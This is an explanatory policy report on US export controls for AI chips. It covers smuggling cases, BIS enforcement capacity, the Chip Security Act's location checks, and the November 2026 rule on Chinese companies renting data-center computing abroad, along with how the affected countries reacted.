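In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

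### What BIS had to work with

BIS had a budget of $191 million when CNAS wrote in June 2025, about 4% of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia hardware. Only about $55 million of it was for export enforcement, and that amount had fallen after inflation even as BIS took on the Russia sanctions and the AI chip rules. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026, a 64% increase.

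In the years just before the AI Diffusion Rule was dropped, BIS had between 500 and 600 staff and only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. It did a little more than 1,000 end-use checks a year across all controlled products, not just chips. David Peters, who runs export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that the US was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

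The Megaspeed audit illustrates what these limits meant in practice. To find out where 136,000 chips were, the government asked Nvidia, which had profited from selling them. Nvidia knows its products and has the staff to visit data centers, so asking it was a sensible way to get a quick answer. But Nvidia also had a strong interest in finding the chips, and outsiders still can't check its second count.

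### Location checks in Congress

Such audits would be much easier if chips could prove where they are. For example, a server in a known place could send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. A chip that doesn't reply may just be switched off, but inspectors would know which chips to check first.

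Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The department could choose location signals or just periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a company that expects one can prepare for it. The Supermicro case supports this argument, since the defendants allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits.

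The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor involved in the technical talks, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing.

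The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to it (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Negotiators hadn't settled the final text by then, so location checks were not yet law.

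### Would better enforcement have done more than wider licensing?

One objection to worldwide licensing is that BIS should first have enforced its existing rules. This objection has some support, since smugglers had moved an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about as much computing power as Chinese companies were using in the countries the gap covered. Stopping the smugglers required no new restrictions on honest buyers in India or Poland. It would also have been cheap, since the White House requested a budget increase of $122 million, less than the value of the Hao Global case.

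In theory, wider licensing would have worked better against the biggest schemes. Megaspeed's purchases and the servers in the Supermicro case each came to nearly three times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country. Under the rule, officials would have seen both buyers' orders before the chips left, whereas BIS usually had to find out afterward under the older rules. But the rule would have come too late for much of this activity. By its compliance date in May 2025, the Supermicro servers were already being shipped and the Megaspeed investigation was a year old.

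CNAS proposed a less strict alternative to the worldwide license requirement, in which BIS would require notice whenever anyone exports, re-exports or resells a controlled AI chip. BIS could have done this under its existing powers. It would have given investigators a list of who had the chips without making anyone wait for permission, and would probably have done most of what the license requirement could do against smuggling. CNAS also suggested requiring buyers to prove their chips' location as a condition of a license, but most sales in Malaysia and Thailand didn't need one.

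Better enforcement wouldn't have stopped lawful rentals, such as Alibaba's use of the chips that Megaspeed did keep in its data centers.

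## What did the November 2026 rule add?

The November 2026 rule added two license requirements. Sellers now need a license to send AI chips to any data center abroad that will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one to sell top-tier chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Local companies in about 125 countries can still buy top-tier chips without a license.

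BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or "SI", in line with an executive order.

The rule is good evidence of what the US government thought the older controls had missed, but it may not show what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their regulations, so BIS's leaders may have disagreed with the rule, or the White House may not have trusted them to write it.

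The timing also points to outside pressure. The scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Megaspeed probably sped the rule up more than it caused it, because BIS had started mapping Chinese rentals in August, before that story broke. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

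BIS put the data center control in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The control covers chips in both tiers of 3A090 and computers containing them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows this position without fully overturning it. The license requirement still applies to the hardware, but a seller now has to consider who will use the hardware over a network as well as who will own it.

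The rule also applies when a data center buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, because the EAR treat a change of use inside a foreign country as a transfer, which can need its own license. For example, a company in Johor that buys 5,000 B200s for Malaysian banks would need a license before switching them all to a Chinese AI developer a year later. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale.

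The firm also points out that the control has no *de minimis* level. The EAR normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of it. Under the new control, a company can't avoid the license requirement by building American chips into a larger foreign machine.

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the headquarters test, but it treats renting chips more favorably than buying them. It reviews applications involving rentals case by case, while Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad face a presumption of denial under the policy published in the Federal Register (2026) in January. ByteDance's subsidiary should therefore expect a refusal if it applied to buy B200s for Malaysia, but a Malaysian company that applied to buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance would have a chance of approval.

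### How much is 12 million TPP?

The threshold converts into chips as follows:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 760 H100s**

**12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 330 B200s**

At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is roughly one megawatt, which is very small for an AI data center. The table compares it with some real and planned clusters. The last belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and was among the world's largest when it opened.

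| Cluster | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3, 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| Tencent's deal in Japan, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance's deal in Malaysia, 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |
| xAI's Colossus in 2024, about 100,000 H100s | 1.6 billion | 132 |

A Chinese company can rent the equivalent of less than 1% of a 2024 frontier training cluster before the control applies, and the largest clusters have grown several times larger since then. The limit is also less than half of what one buyer could have received each year under the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception.

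It isn't so low that it stops all serious work, though. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. On 758 H100s, the most that fit under the threshold, that would take:

**2,800,000 ÷ 758 = about 3,700 hours, or five months**

A patient Chinese developer could therefore still rent enough chips in one place to train a model of V3's size, but not, realistically, a much larger one. 758 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights.

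A developer might also rent 700 chips from each of several data centers, so BIS added up the computing power of "linked data centers", sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training one model across several sites would normally require that kind of connection, but running a finished model wouldn't, because separate copies can answer users without exchanging results. The provision therefore limits large-scale training much more effectively than it limits a company that spreads its everyday AI services across many small sites.

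It is also a little unclear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. BIS's explanation refers to both "an entity" and "companies." If the limit applied to each customer, a data center could rent out 750 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests that BIS adds the customers' chips together. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up chips to be important subjects for public comments. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

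### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers them less dangerous than other AI. They are also a large part of Chinese internet companies' work abroad, so the exception means a lot of ordinary business doesn't need a license.

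The rule could be difficult to enforce because the chips that recommend videos can also train language models, and ByteDance does both on a huge scale. A data center operator may know that ByteDance has rented 10,000 chips without being able to see what they are running, and BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing assumed that operators can't see this. Unless BIS demands logs or inspections, the operator would mostly have to rely on what its customer says.

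### Who has to check the customers

BIS expects data centers, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including by finding out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls part of a customer, even indirectly. This goes further than the license requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A 20% Chinese stake in a Singaporean company doesn't by itself trigger that requirement, but a data center with that company as a customer is still expected to know about the stake.

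The burden is heaviest for companies at the start of the supply chain. A Taiwanese server maker selling to a data center in Japan now has to consider the data center's customers, and perhaps those customers' customers, because the rule covers "direct or indirect" access.

The high volume makes this more reasonable than it sounds. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year to rent, and a data center operator should know quite a lot about a customer who spends that much. The checks will work less well against front companies and resellers that hide the real customer.

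### The 90-day deadline and older rentals

Data centers that were already supplying more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

That threat is odd because a company that violates the EAR normally faces fines or prosecution, not restrictions on what it can buy later. BIS probably chose it because a data center with its chips already installed doesn't export anything by continuing to serve an old customer, so there may not have been a transaction for which BIS could clearly require a license. The threat could still be effective, since a data center that can't buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors, and BIS could use the Entity List to cut off its supply.

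BIS also commented on the legality of earlier rentals, and Morrison Foerster considers those comments open to challenge. The comments matter because the government has five years to bring a case, and because General Prohibition 10 might apply to chips involved in an illegal transaction. BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions give the data centers the stronger argument, at least for ordinary commercial customers. BIS would hardly have needed a new section of the EAR if the older rules had already prohibited these rentals.

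That defense is weaker for a company that bought chips on behalf of a particular Chinese customer, because that customer might have been the real buyer. It also wouldn't help anyone who knew the customer was working for China's military intelligence.

### Five more countries

The second new requirement covers top-tier chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

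The next table shows how the new requirements apply together when a buyer orders enough B200s to exceed the threshold and the named customer would use most of them for AI training.

| Owner and location of the data center | Main customer | License after November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Not needed, but the seller must report |
| US company in Malaysia | Chinese AI developer | Needed |
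| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Needed |
| Indian company in India | Indian bank | Not needed |
| Indian company in India | Chinese AI developer | Needed |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in India | Its parent | Needed, with a presumption of denial |

The evidence for including the four Southeast Asian countries is fairly strong. US prosecutors allege that smugglers sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand, Megaspeed is based in Singapore, and servers with AI chips had been passing through Indonesia. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objects that the rule includes no reason for this, and suggests that the most likely one is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data center.

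If that is right, BIS may have had the recommender exception in mind. TikTok could say that its chips in Pecém only recommend videos, which would take them outside the data center control. But the exception doesn't appear to cover the country requirement, so a Brazilian company that owned the site would still need a license to get the chips. Covering the whole country is a broad way to target one project, however, because even a Brazilian university with no Chinese connections has to apply.

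The exemption for US companies will probably cause more resentment than the choice of countries. Microsoft can fill a data center in Johor without asking BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for permission to buy the same servers. The security argument for the exemption is that the US government can more easily investigate and punish American companies. But the Supermicro case and ByteDance's use of an Oracle cluster in Johor show that Chinese users can still get access to chips through American companies. The data center control addresses arrangements like Oracle's, but not smuggling.

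### What BIS repealed and what it kept

For 18 months, exporters had to work out which parts of the EAR BIS was ignoring. The new rule mostly ended that.

| Part of the AI Diffusion Rule | After November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement for top-tier chips | Repealed |
| Country caps, which limited licenses under that requirement | No longer have any function |
| License exceptions for small orders and for companies based in favored countries | Repealed |
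| Control on the weights of the largest closed models (4E091) | Repealed |
| License exception for server manufacturing (ACM) | Kept |
| Worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips | Kept |

BIS restored the older requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 by rewriting the paragraph of section 742.6 that had contained the worldwide requirement. It added the five new countries to the same paragraph. Exporters can now find in the EAR the country list that BIS had been applying all along.

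The new data center control depended on keeping the worldwide foreign direct product rule. Without that rule, a chip made in Taiwan for a Japanese data center that serves Tencent might have been outside US jurisdiction, in which case BIS couldn't have required a license for it.

The manufacturing exception for server makers probably matters more now than it did before, since the license list includes Malaysia and Thailand.

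The new rule, by contrast, is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule for small buyers in the five countries because it drops the small-order exception. A Malaysian research institute that wanted 100 H100s could have bought them in 2025 under the AI Diffusion Rule by signing a certificate. It now seems to need a license. This change is hard to justify on security grounds. BIS could have kept the exception with a lower limit, as some former officials had suggested, and avoided many small applications.

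The rule lets shipments already on their way go ahead for 30 days under certain conditions. The rule took effect before the public could comment on it, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise it.

### Reactions from the affected countries

Malaysia has the most at stake. Investors have put nearly $100 billion into its data centers since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators on November 18 that they should comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini reported that the government would notify its 117 approved projects once Washington officially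 communicated the requirements.

By December, Johari was asking the US for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips and complaining to parliament that Malaysia couldn't enforce the rule without them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). His complaint is fair, because Malaysia doesn't administer US export law, yet BIS has threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with consequences such as import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. The US government may not have a complete list to share, because sellers to locally owned Malaysian companies didn't need licenses before November.

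Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position on December 1, accepting the rule for American companies but rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He accepted the part that burdens Malaysia least, since American companies are exempt from the country requirement. His government can't exempt anyone else, because BIS controls the chips. A Taiwanese server maker that ships them to Johor without a license risks punishment whatever Malaysia has agreed to.

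Singapore was more accommodating. Its ministries said they were talking to affected companies and US authorities about the rule's scope (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). A government spokesperson defended the country as "a trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further, offering to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The government evidently hopes for something in return, as Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said Singapore was seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

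The UAE's experience suggests that this approach could work. It cooperated against smuggling and promised large investments, and BIS exempted its main buyers.

In Brazil, President Lula's government was assessing the rule's impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warned that the rule could affect a supercomputer the federal government wants to buy and private data centers it has encouraged through the Redata program. Queiroz also noted that the rule is a license requirement, not a general embargo. The governments of Thailand and Indonesia made no widely reported response.

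Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. That seems too pessimistic about American cloud companies' projects, which can continue. But the danger is real for data centers built for Chinese customers, who had reserved much of the region's new capacity. The future of those data centers depends on how many licenses BIS grants, which is hard to predict because BIS decides case by case.

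China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning the application of US law outside US territory, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two countries' presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also called for talks. Beijing had reason to think the new rule might be negotiable, because the United States had suspended the Affiliates Rule after a trade deal with China.

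John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. That is roughly true of Blackwell sales, but under the new rule BIS can still license a data center to rent those chips to a Chinese company.

### What still needs no license

Unless the Entity List or an end-use control applies, companies can still do the following without a license:

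- **Sell any number of top-tier chips to locally owned buyers in most countries.** The new requirement covers five of the 130 countries that the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted and the older list did not. India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and the Philippines are among the other 125. Buyers in favored countries such as Japan and Germany don't need a license either.
- **Supply American-owned data centers in the five new countries**, as long as the seller files its reports and the data center stays under the limit for Chinese customers.
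- **Rent up to 12 million TPP to Chinese companies** from a data center or group of linked data centers.
- **Rent larger amounts for commercial recommender systems.**
- **Rent chips inside the United States to Chinese companies.** The new control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, and BIS describes it as covering "overseas data centers". It therefore doesn't seem to reach chips that never leave the country.
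- **Send model weights abroad**, including those of the largest closed models.

The exemption for data centers inside the United States seems odd in a rule about remote access, because a Chinese developer gets the same computing power from a B200 in Texas as from one in Johor. BIS may have thought it could monitor American data centers more easily. It may also have lacked the authority to restrict them, since the Export Control Reform Act gives it power over exports, and a company that buys chips in Texas and keeps them there hasn't exported anything.
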